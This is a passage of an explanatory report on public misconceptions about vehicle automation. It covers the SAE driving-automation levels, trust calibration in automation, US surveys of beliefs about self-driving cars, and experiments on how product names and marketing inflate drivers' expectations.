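# Public Misconceptions About Automation and Their Effect on AI Oversight Policy

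## Automation levels and trust calibration

In almost every car on sale today that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, the driver still has to watch the road. Some drivers believe the car does this for them. They overestimate its level of automation, which is how much of a task a machine does by itself. Other people underestimate automation, such as a passenger who assumes that someone in an office steers a driverless taxi the whole way.

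Mistakes of this sort can get people hurt. They might also distort policy, since voters and officials who misjudge what a machine does may ask for the wrong rules. Testing whether this happens requires an agreed way to describe how automated a system is, and one exists for cars.

### The six levels of driving automation

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. A committee at SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, divided driving into jobs and asked who does each one. The jobs are steering and controlling speed, watching for and reacting to other cars, pedestrians and debris, and taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, such as a type of road, a range of speeds or fair weather. Choosing the destination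 does not count as driving.

| Level | SAE International's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot cope | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
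| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a competent human could drive |

A Level 0 car may still have automatic emergency braking, because SAE International's scale excludes features that act only momentarily and do not change who is driving. A Level 1 system continuously controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is a familiar example. A Level 2 system controls both together. It also detects much of what happens on the road, such as the car in front braking, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it throughout and take over immediately when necessary.

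At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, typically only in limited conditions such as slow motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel can stop watching but has to remain available. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user". They respond to the system's alerts and should also notice an obvious breakdown, such as a broken suspension part, without one. At Level 4 nobody has to stay ready. If a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway while the occupant is asleep, it brings the car to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on roads and weather, though the car may still pull over and wait in a white-out, as a sensible driver would.

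The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for public understanding, because at Level 3 the system takes over the job of watching the road from the driver. The two levels can feel alike to the driver, since in both the wheel can turn by itself while the driver's hands are in their lap. But a Level 3 driver may look down and read, while a Level 2 driver who looks down at a phone is no longer providing the supervision that the system's designers assumed. SAE International therefore groups Levels 0 to 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Confusingly, regulators and journalists mostly call Level 2 "driver assistance", which is SAE International's name for Level 1.

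The committee does not use "self-driving" or "autonomous". People use "self-driving" both for cars with no driver in them and for cars in which a system does any part of the driving, so two people who agree on every fact about a car can still disagree about whether it is self-driving.

### A level is not a grade

SAE International's automation levels describe a division of roles between the user and the system, and SAE insists that they are not scores out of five. The manufacturer sets a feature's level by designing it for a certain use and instructing the owner accordingly. No set of outside tests can establish that level. The levels are also technical categories, not legal ones, so they do not by themselves determine who pays after a crash.

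The SAE level definitions have some odd consequences. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, though a negligent one. A prototype that its makers intend as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises from inside. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, yet they are easier to build than a Level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather. SAE International does not allow fractional or qualified levels, so the "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" of the trade press are Level 2.

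A system with a lower automation level can do more of the driving than one with a higher level. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW decided to drop a Level 3 system it had sold since 2024. The system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h, but the driver could read emails while it ran. BMW chose instead a Level 2 system that runs at up to 130 km/h, can change lanes, and costs €1,450 in another BMW model, the iX3. It does more driving on more roads, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The same mismatch occurs on a larger scale with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also Level 2. In August 2026, TechSpot ran the headline *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, but those owners remain responsible for the car at every moment.

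Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures, though owners have some reason to judge a system by its results rather than its automation level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system misses something dangerous once every 20,000 km on average. If such events come at random, a driver who covers 10,000 km with it has about a 60% chance (*e* to the power of −0.5) of never seeing one. Most such drivers would therefore have a spotless but misleading record.

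As the objection shows, the mistaken belief is ambiguous. "The car can watch the road" is partly true as a description of what a good Level 2 system detects, but false if it means that the driver may stop watching. If a survey question does not separate these two meanings, researchers will count some people as mistaken who had only the first in mind.

### What is on the road in late 2026

In China, the largest car market, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 driver assistance as of July 2026, according to government figures in Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The ministry's figure in January was a little over 60%, according to Ma (2026), in *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*. A more advanced version that follows a navigation route was in 34.2% of new cars.

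Carmakers have meanwhile pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz brought the first such system to the United States in late 2023, and *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran) reported its withdrawal, perhaps temporary, in January 2026. BMW followed. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its own programme in 2025, according to the market analysts S&P Global (2026), who also quote BMW's head of research and development as saying that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

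China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. An official whom Ma quotes warned against reading the approvals as a broad liberalization. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) reports that in April the carmakers were running tightly regulated trials, at low speed and in a single lane, and had not launched the cars commercially. People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that one of the fleets had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October. A dozen or so private cars might cover that in a year. China's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list compiled with the help of language models.

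The cars that actually drive with nobody supervising from the driver's seat are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers within mapped areas at Level 4. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported at the start of December that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that fleets were growing on three continents. Tesla runs its Robotaxi service in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on slower roads, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, all of its cars still have safety drivers. Lambert says this is because Tesla does not want to give California the data the state requires for anything above Level 2. If that is right, a company may stay at a level for reasons unrelated to how well its software drives.

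As of October 2026, Tesla did not offer private buyers a car that was allowed to drive unsupervised, and no other carmaker seems to have done so either. Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and Lambert points out that the plan amounts to owners lending their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, inside the zones where Robotaxi already operates. Tesla also said that it was trying to deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, wondered what a buyer would do with one before the unsupervised software arrived.

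Driverless cars exist in 2026, and some people ride in them. People who overestimate their own car's automation wrongly assume it can do what a robotaxi in Las Vegas can do, and sometimes the same manufacturer makes both.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

An automation level specifies who should be monitoring the system, but whether anyone does depends largely on trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors* that predates the SAE scale, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the machine can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Overtrust lies above the line, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", lies below it.

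It is not enough for trust to be calibrated on average. Lee and See add resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions. A driver who trusts a system equally on an empty motorway and in roadworks in the rain has poor resolution. A driver with specific trust might rightly trust a car to hold its lane but doubt that it will stop at a red light.

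Poor calibration is a mismatch between trust and capability, while overestimating the automation level is a mistake about the division of roles, so either error can occur without the other. A driver may know that a car is Level 2 and still trust it too much, or think it is Level 3 and watch the road anyway out of nervousness. Calibration is also hard to measure, because researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and capability with metrics such as failures per kilometre, which have no common unit. It is much easier to show that trust rose while the machine stayed the same than to determine the point at which trust matches capability.

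The standard terms for how people misjudge their reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

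Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms. Even a good alarm can drive people to ignore it when the danger is rare. If a danger is present in one check out of 1,000, an alarm that catches 99% of dangers and sounds wrongly in 1% of safe checks will sound, over 1,000 checks, about once for a real danger and about ten times for nothing. About ten alarms in eleven are false, so an operator has an understandable reason to stop listening.

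"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" applies the term "abuse" to designers and managers who automate whatever they can without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving people with the remaining tasks. Level 2 driving automation arguably fits this description. The system takes over steering and speed control, which kept the driver busy, and leaves the driver to keep watch. Some misuse may therefore result from how the driver's job is designed, and would persist even if every driver understood the levels.

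Misuse does not prove a false belief either. In Lee and See's framework, which they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about a machine feed trust, trust feeds an intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes behaviour if time, workload and effort allow. They describe misuse as people inadvertently violating the machine's assumptions. That hardly fits the drivers in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026), who post videos of themselves asleep or playing games at the wheel and defeat the system that checks their attention for fun. Someone who fools a driver monitor presumably knows that the car expects a driver. These owners may overtrust the car, but it is harder to argue that they have mistaken its automation level.

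Misconceptions distort policy only through a series of steps, and Lee and See cover only the middle ones. First, people meet a claim about a system, perhaps in a product name, an advertisement or a news story. They form a belief about how much the system does, and that belief shapes their trust in it and their use of it. Belief and trust then affect whether they want the government to ban the technology, restrict it or leave it alone, and legislators turn that preference into a rule. Any of these steps can fail. A buyer can discount a grand name on a brochure, an owner can trust a car too much and still favour strict laws, and an agency can write its rule from crash reports without consulting public opinion. Showing that a name inflates beliefs is therefore not enough to show that it changes a law.

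## What surveys show about beliefs in self-driving cars

Most surveys of beliefs about automated cars have been done in the United States. Two of their results look especially bad, but both came from imprecise questions that people with quite different beliefs could have answered the same way. In 2018, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car by themselves. In 2021, only 37% of vehicle owners could pick out a correct definition of a fully automated car.

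### The surveys from 2018 to 2026

AAA (2018), the federation of American motor clubs, surveyed 1,003 adults in October 2018 by calling random landline and mobile numbers. It found that 40% expected driver support systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves, with a margin of error of four percentage points. These were Level 2 systems sold by Tesla, Nissan and Volvo. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that AAA found this belief was more common among younger people, at 59% of millennials, 40% of Generation X and 27% of baby boomers.

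AAA had also tested four cars with such systems on a track. In one test, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, and the driver had to step in to avoid a crash in three of the four cars.

In June and July 2021, J.D. Power, a market research company, worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey 4,000 American vehicle owners (J.D. Power, 2021). It showed them seven descriptions and asked them to choose the one that defined a fully automated, self-driving vehicle. It accepted two answers, based on SAE International's Levels 4 and 5, and 37% of owners chose one of them. Another 55% chose descriptions that J.D. Power classed as driver assistance. In the same survey, 19% thought that fully automated cars were already on sale.

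AAA surveyed Americans on the subject again in January 2023. According to ITS Digest (2023), which carried AAA's announcement, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car "without any supervision". Nearly one driver in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. This time AAA used a panel designed to represent American households. Most members answered online, 949 qualified for the study, and the margin of error was 4.3 percentage points.

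J.D. Power kept repeating its quiz, and *Riding into the Future* (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, 2024) gives the full distribution of answers for 2023 and 2024. The descriptions below are shortened, and each is matched to the nearest SAE level.

| Description of a "fully automated, self-driving" vehicle | Nearest SAE level | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System does all the driving in all situations | 5 | 24% | 27% |
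| System does all the driving in some situations, and the driver never has to take over | 4 | 14% | 16% |
| System does most of the driving in some situations, but might ask the driver to take over | 3 | 21% | 20% |
| System helps with steering and speed; hands can be off the wheel, eyes on the road | 2 | 20% | 16% |
| System helps with steering and speed; hands on the wheel, eyes on the road | 2 | 13% | 12% |
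| System helps with steering or speed, but not both at once | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Driver does everything | 0 | 4% | 6% |

J.D. Power counted the first two rows as correct, for a total of 38% in 2023 and 43% in 2024. By April 2026 the total had reached 58%, according to its *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), which was based on responses from 2,898 vehicle owners.

### What owners believe about their own cars

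Most people in these surveys did not own the systems in question. Owners might be expected to understand the systems better because they use them and have the manual. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. About 315 owners drove cars from each of four companies, Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan, and all of them used their Level 2 system at least sometimes.

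In one question, Mueller and colleagues showed owners a video of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond if the driver steered this way while the system was steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems had a cooperative design, meaning they stayed on and steered together with the driver. Tesla's and GM's switched off lane centering as soon as the driver steered, and GM's resumed only after the driver had returned the car to the middle of the lane.

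Most owners of every brand thought their system would stay on, so most Ford and Nissan owners were right and most Tesla and GM owners were wrong. Answers were distributed similarly across the four brands, which suggests that people were reporting how they expect any such system to behave. If a GM driver nudges the car away from a lorry and then relaxes, thinking the system is still steering, there may be nothing steering the car.

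Many of the owners also misjudged whether they could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's and Nissan's systems required hands on the wheel, yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. GM's and Ford's systems did allow hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought theirs was not designed for extended hands-free use, even though Mueller and colleagues say the feature was advertised a lot.

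Neither mistake is strictly about the automation level. All four systems were Level 2 whether or not the driver's hands were on the wheel, and a driver can take both hands off and still watch the road. Owners could also think highly of a system and still supervise it. After watching a video in which a pickup truck with a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane, 40% of Tesla owners thought Autopilot would steer better than they would and 33% thought it would steer worse, yet 75% said they would have both hands on the wheel.

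The survey probably overstates how well owners in general understand their systems. Before it began, each person had to look at a picture of their brand's dashboard and find where it showed the set speed, the car ahead and the lane centering. That test removed 1,491 people, presumably including many of those who understood their systems least. However, the remaining owners came from online panels and described what they would do, which may differ from what they do in traffic.

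People's estimates of their own knowledge are a poor guide to who is mistaken. In J.D. Power's 2021 quiz, 37% of people who said they knew nothing at all about automated vehicles chose a correct definition, compared with 32% of those who claimed more knowledge. (A Streetsblog USA article attributed the 32% to Tesla owners, but J.D. Power's announcement gives it for people who claimed more knowledge.) J.D. Power concluded that people are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

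The five-point gap is weak evidence because J.D. Power did not publish the sizes of the two groups. If each had 500 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But a year later, the *J.D. Power 2022 U.S. Mobility Confidence Index (MCI) Study* (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, 2022) again found that people who claimed more knowledge scored lower. The safer conclusion is that claimed knowledge did not help. Owning a Tesla helped only slightly, if at all. In 2021, 16% of Tesla owners thought fully automated cars were on sale, compared with 19% of all respondents.

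This makes an earlier, more encouraging result hard to interpret. In 2018, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety showed a national sample a three-minute video about the automation levels, then asked participants how well they understood the levels (*Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety*, 2019). Among licensed drivers, 68% said very well or excellently, but the foundation did not test their understanding.

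### What the questions measured

Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an op-ed for Streetsblog USA that J.D. Power's 2021 quiz asked a nonsense question. J.D. Power had graded the answers by SAE International's standard. Under that standard, which also avoids the term "self-driving", it is incorrect to call a Level 4 feature "fully automated", so one of the two answers J.D. Power marked as right was wrong. Koopman thought this made the results essentially meaningless.

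If only people who chose "all situations" counted as correct, the share of correct answers would fall from 38% to 24% in 2023 and from 43% to 27% in 2024. That seems unfair to people who chose the second description, which exactly fits a robotaxi that drives with nobody at the wheel inside one city. Most people would call that car fully automated. Koopman's criticism is stronger as an objection to the quiz as a whole, since it tested whether people used two words as engineers do, and engineers themselves avoid one of them.

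The 55% who "described driver assistance" in 2021 are a mixed group too. They evidently included people who chose the third row of the table, in which the system does most of the driving but might ask the driver to take over. That is closest to Level 3, which SAE International classes as automated driving. In 2024, 20% of all answers were for the third row, and 31% were for the three driver-assistance rows below it. So a good part of the headline error came from confusing Level 3 with Levels 4 and 5, which is a smaller mistake than confusing driver assistance with self-driving.

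Even the people in those lower rows may not have held a false belief about any car. In 2024, 28% said a "fully automated" vehicle is one whose driver must keep watching the road. If they own a Level 2 car and call it fully automated, they are using the wrong term but understand what the driver must do. Their mistake could even lead them to underestimate a vehicle's automation. Someone who thinks "fully automated" means help with steering may hear about a fully automated taxi and picture a driver inside.

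Boor and colleagues' 2022 study gave owners a description of a Level 2 system, including the driver's duty to stay attentive, and asked them to choose a term for it from a list. The most popular choices were "assisted driving" (22%) and "driver assistance" (17%). Only 4% chose "full self-driving" and 2% "driverless". When asked instead to match names to descriptions, 56% matched "fully automated, self-driving" to a description that J.D. Power classed as driver assistance. People apparently name a system sensibly when told what it does, but misjudge what it does when they have only the name, which is often the case outside surveys.

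Owners in that study confused Levels 2 and 3, and "assisted driving" was their most popular term for both. J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reported that people were willing to do the same things in a Level 3 car as in a Level 2 car, such as texting, and that they saw no difference in responsibility between driving and being ready to take over. This confusion can make drivers needlessly careful in a Level 3 car or careless in a Level 2 car.

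Guessing also inflates the scores. Someone who picked blindly among the seven descriptions would have a 29% chance of choosing one of the two accepted answers. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed blindly, a score of 37% would mean that only about 12% knew it, and a score of 58% that about 41% did. These estimates are rough because real guesses are not spread evenly, as the 3% who chose the sixth row suggests. Still, 37% is not far above the 29% expected from blind guessing.

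AAA's question had a different weakness, which is that "drive the car by itself" could mean either that the system steers and controls speed or that nobody needs to watch it. In an interview for the AAA Foundation's 2018 study, a person with a Level 2 car said, "It's able to drive itself quite well." That fairly describes a good Level 2 system on a motorway, but AAA could have counted it as an error. AAA's 2018 announcement did not print the question either. If people only had to agree or disagree, some of the 40% may reflect response bias, a tendency to agree whatever the question.

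By 2023 AAA's wording included "without any supervision", which removes most of the ambiguity, and the share fell to 22%. The two figures are better read as answers to different questions than as evidence that the public's error halved in five years, because AAA had also moved from telephone calls to a mostly online panel and based the result on those panel members who qualified for the study. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) says its results cannot be directly compared with earlier years because the methodology changed, and AAA repeated the warning in its 2023 announcement for all years before 2021.

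AAA's surveys found fewer mistaken people when the wording was stricter. The share was 40% for a system that drives by itself, 22% for one that does so without supervision, and nearly 10% for a car that drives while its owner sleeps. The last two figures come from the same survey, but the samples otherwise differ, so the pattern is only suggestive. The sleep question is also the hardest to misread. Around one driver in ten is a much smaller problem than 40%, but if that proportion held among the more than 200 million licensed drivers in the US, it would be over 20 million people.

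Some survey answers that used to be wrong are now right. The statement "Self-driving cars are on the road" was false for the public in October 2018, when nobody could hail a taxi without a driver, but it is now true of robotaxis in several cities. In a 2023 J.D. Power survey, 22% of people named "Tesla" or "Autopilot" as fully automated cars that a person could buy, which J.D. Power counted as a mistake. That answer would still be wrong about the Teslas on sale today, but Tesla now runs robotaxis as well. If a pollster asked only whether Tesla makes self-driving cars, someone who had read about the robotaxis and someone who thought it was safe to sleep at the wheel of a Tesla would both answer "yes".

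Since robotaxis arrived, some people have also made the opposite error of overlooking driverless cars that already exist. In August 2024, Boor and colleagues asked owners when fully automated vehicles would be ready for various uses. Robotaxis were already carrying passengers, but only 14% of owners said that such a service was available. Slightly more, 16%, wrongly said that they could already buy or lease a fully automated car. Some of the other 86% may have been thinking of their own town, or may have taken "ready" to mean ready everywhere. Still, far more owners overlooked the robotaxis than believed that they could buy or lease a fully automated car.

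In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 81% knew that companies offer ride-hailing in self-driving cars. About 7% had ridden in one. J.D. Power had earlier asked a different question, so the results do not measure a rise from 14% to 81%, but the difference is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

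### Better scores and unchanged comfort

Of these measures, only J.D. Power's quiz was repeated in much the same form over several years. The answer options that Streetsblog USA quoted from 2021 match those of 2024. J.D. Power also publishes a 0-to-100 index of how comfortable people are with fully automated vehicles, which combines questions about riding in them, sharing the road with them and buying one.

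| Survey | Vehicle owners | Chose an accepted definition | Comfort index |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2021 | 4,000 | 37% | 42 |
| June 2022 | 4,000 | 35% | 39 |
| July 2023 | 3,000 | 38% | 37 |
| August 2024 | 3,000 | 43% | 39 |
| April 2026 | 2,898 | 58% | 39 |

The score rose 15 points between 2024 and 2026, far more than chance would produce in random samples of this size, where a difference of about 2.5 points would be notable. But J.D. Power's samples are not random. For the 2022 and 2024 studies, it recruited people from a non-probability panel and then balanced the results by age, region and gender. A change in the panel's membership could therefore move the score, but it would have to be a large change to account for 15 points.

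J.D. Power's 2026 announcement gives only the total, so it is less certain what people learned. The spread of robotaxis is a plausible cause of the gain. J.D. Power (2026) lists Austin, Dallas, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco as cities where they now operate. If robotaxis were responsible, most of the gain should have gone to the second description, a system that does all the driving in some situations. In that case people would have learned something true and useful about driverless taxis, but their views of their own cars might not have changed. In 2026, 42% still chose a description that J.D. Power counted as wrong.

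Comfort did not increase between 2022 and 2026. The index was 39 in both years, although the share of owners who chose an accepted definition rose from 35% to 58%. In 2026, fewer than one in four people told J.D. Power they would be comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. In Batur and Pendyala's separate survey, nearly the same share, 24.7%, were comfortable riding alone.

A second long series also shows no rise in comfort with self-driving cars, and it looks worse for the industry than the first. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports on yearly surveys from 2019 to 2025, each with about 2,000 people from a panel recruited by random sampling. The foundation first explained the levels of automation in a video, so the answers depend less on what people imagined "self-driving" to mean.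 Comfort with Level 5 fell over the period for private cars, rental cars, taxis and buses, and rose only for trains. The foundation kept its definitions fixed to compare years, and it concedes that they are now dated. It also left out people who said they understood little or nothing about the levels.

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are an exception. In J.D. Power's 2023 study, their index was 67, against 37 for everyone else, which J.D. Power took as a sign that experience builds confidence. It may, but riders were not a random sample of the public. Batur and Pendyala found in 2026 that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were already more comfortable with self-driving cars, with an index of 51 for Generation Z and 24 for baby boomers in 2022. Some of the 30-point gap must therefore come from differences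 between the people who ride in robotaxis and those who don't.

The flat index also does not prove that knowledge has no effect on comfort. J.D. Power surveyed different people each time, so it could not track whether individuals changed their minds after learning the right definition. Some may have become keener once they understood what a robotaxi does, while others may have liked the idea less after realising that "fully automated" meant no driver. If these changes offset each other, the average would stay at 39.

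## How names and advertising shape expectations

Surveys can show which owners misunderstand their cars, but they rarely show why. In a survey by Mueller and colleagues, 45% of Tesla owners wrongly said they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. The name Autopilot may have misled them, but people who buy Teslas may also differ from other buyers, and some may have tried it and found that nothing bad happened. Nissan owners made the same mistake about ProPILOT Assist almost as often (38%), and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13.

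To show that a name causes a belief, researchers have to compare people who are alike except for the name they hear. In practice, this means choosing at random who hears which name.

### What people infer from a name

The early studies mostly measured what the words mean to people. In *What's in a Name*, Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues (2017) asked people online how much automation they expected from various features, based on their names. People expected less when the name contained "Cruise". Names containing "Assist" seemed to leave them unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around.

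Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, had drivers rate 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). They gave separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring, the task that separates Level 2 from Level 3. Several terms implied more or less automation than their technical definitions specified or the cars could provide. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, summarise Nees's result as showing that people associate "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than the brand names of other Level 2 systems. However, a driver who thinks the word implies a self-driving car may still know that a Tesla needs supervision.

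Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, came closer to testing beliefs about real products. In 2018 he surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers by telephone. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, and said whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. The interviewers did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

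According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of survey respondents who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the four other system names. Six percent thought napping would be all right while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. "Autopilot" also had the highest share for every other activity in the survey, including reading and texting, while the other four names differed much less from one another.

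About 800 people heard each name, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 15 points. Because the names were assigned at random, the people who heard "Autopilot" were not more gullible or enthusiastic than the rest. Hearing that name made people more likely to call these activities safe. This is better evidence of a cause than the surveys of owners provide.

It does not show that the word itself was responsible, though. By 2018 Autopilot was much more famous than Driving Assistant Plus, and many drivers would have recognised the name as Tesla's without being told. They may have been reporting what they had heard about Teslas. If so, the name might have a smaller effect for another company, and Tesla might keep some of the effect after dropping the name.

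Answering yes to the nap question is the clearest sign of overestimation, because nobody can supervise a car while asleep. The question also showed the smallest absolute effect, with about 48 people answering yes for "Autopilot" and 24 for a typical other name. Some of those 24 may have misheard the question or answered yes to everything. Such response bias should affect all five names about equally, so the three-point difference estimates the name's effect better than the 6% for "Autopilot" alone.

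Some people also underestimated a system when answering the hands-off question. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but at most a third of the people who heard its name thought this was safe. Based on the names alone, people were most willing to let go of the wheel with a system that required their hands on it. Mueller and colleagues found that many GM owners later made a similar mistake about their own cars. "Cruise" probably reminds people of cruise control, which does not steer the car.

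Tesla objected that the survey did not represent owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that the company gives owners clear instructions. This is a fair reason not to use the 48% as an estimate of what Tesla drivers believe. But people choosing a car, passengers and voters often know little more about Autopilot than its name.

Another defence of the name "Autopilot" is that it is accurate, because an aeroplane's autopilot flies the plane while the pilots monitor it, which is roughly how a Level 2 system works. But most drivers are not pilots and may not know this. Singer and Jenness quote Christopher Hart, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, who worried after a fatal Tesla crash that the word might lead drivers to think they need not pay any attention.

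### One car with two descriptions

Teoh gave drivers only a system's name, whereas buyers also see brochures and videos and may take a test drive. Singer and Jenness, of the research company Westat, tested whether the way a company presents a system still matters after people have received instructions and driven the car.

Researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never driven with a Level 2 system. All of them used the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the logos covered and the name withheld. Half learned about a feature called "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Within each half, 15 people read a booklet, 15 watched a video and 15 rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

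The two versions differed in more than the name. The DriveAssist booklet called the feature "a driver assistance technology", and the AutonoDrive booklet called it "a hands-free and feet-free autonomous driving technology". The DriveAssist driver was pictured with her hands in her lap near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive driver with her hands behind her head, smiling. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically lifted his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

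Singer and Jenness say that neither version contained false information or left out anything important about safety. Both told drivers to pay attention, to be ready to take over, and that the system responded only to vehicles in front. But the AutonoDrive booklet announced that the future of driving was here and that "it's self-driving", which is false of a Level 2 system in the sense most people would give the word. In the matching passages that Singer and Jenness print side by side, only the DriveAssist version tells drivers not to use a hand-held device.

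After the training, the drivers answered a questionnaire, then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with the system on and answered many of the same questions again. The table shows the share who thought the system would "probably" or "definitely" cope without the driver doing anything. The last two rows instead show the share who said they would be more willing to do a given activity with the system on than without it.

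| | DriveAssist, before drive | AutonoDrive, before drive | DriveAssist, after drive | AutonoDrive, after drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a car moving into your lane from alongside | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Avoids a car ahead that brakes hard | 64% | 84% | 80% | 96% |
| Avoids stopped traffic ahead | 67% | 91% | 76% | 98% |
| Slows for a tight curve when the set speed is too high | 27% | 56% | 62% | 67% |
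| More willing to eat | 27% | 65% | 40% | 73% |
| More willing to hold a phone conversation with the phone in hand | 13% | 45% | 22% | 45% |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight collision scenarios and in seven of 18 scenarios about speed and lane-keeping. With 26 comparisons and a 5% threshold, chance would produce one or two significant results, not 15. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since the system slowed down for traffic ahead. But it could not respond to cars alongside, and both groups knew this from what they had been told.

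The AutonoDrive group believed the system had limits. None of them thought it would cope with heavy rain or heavy snow, while a few of the DriveAssist drivers did. Singer and Jenness write that the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident even in the scenarios where the difference was not significant, but on the measure used in the table, its share was lower in five of those scenarios.

Across both groups, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly chose the statement that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The AutonoDrive materials inflated people's ideas of what the system could handle without changing their idea of who was responsible. This error is probably milder than that of Teoh's respondents who thought they could safely nap, though a driver who expects the car to avoid a merging lorry has less reason to watch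 for it. The comparison suggests that a few minutes of clear instruction can correct drivers' beliefs about their role while leaving their beliefs about the system's abilities inflated.

### What drivers did, and what changed after 31 miles

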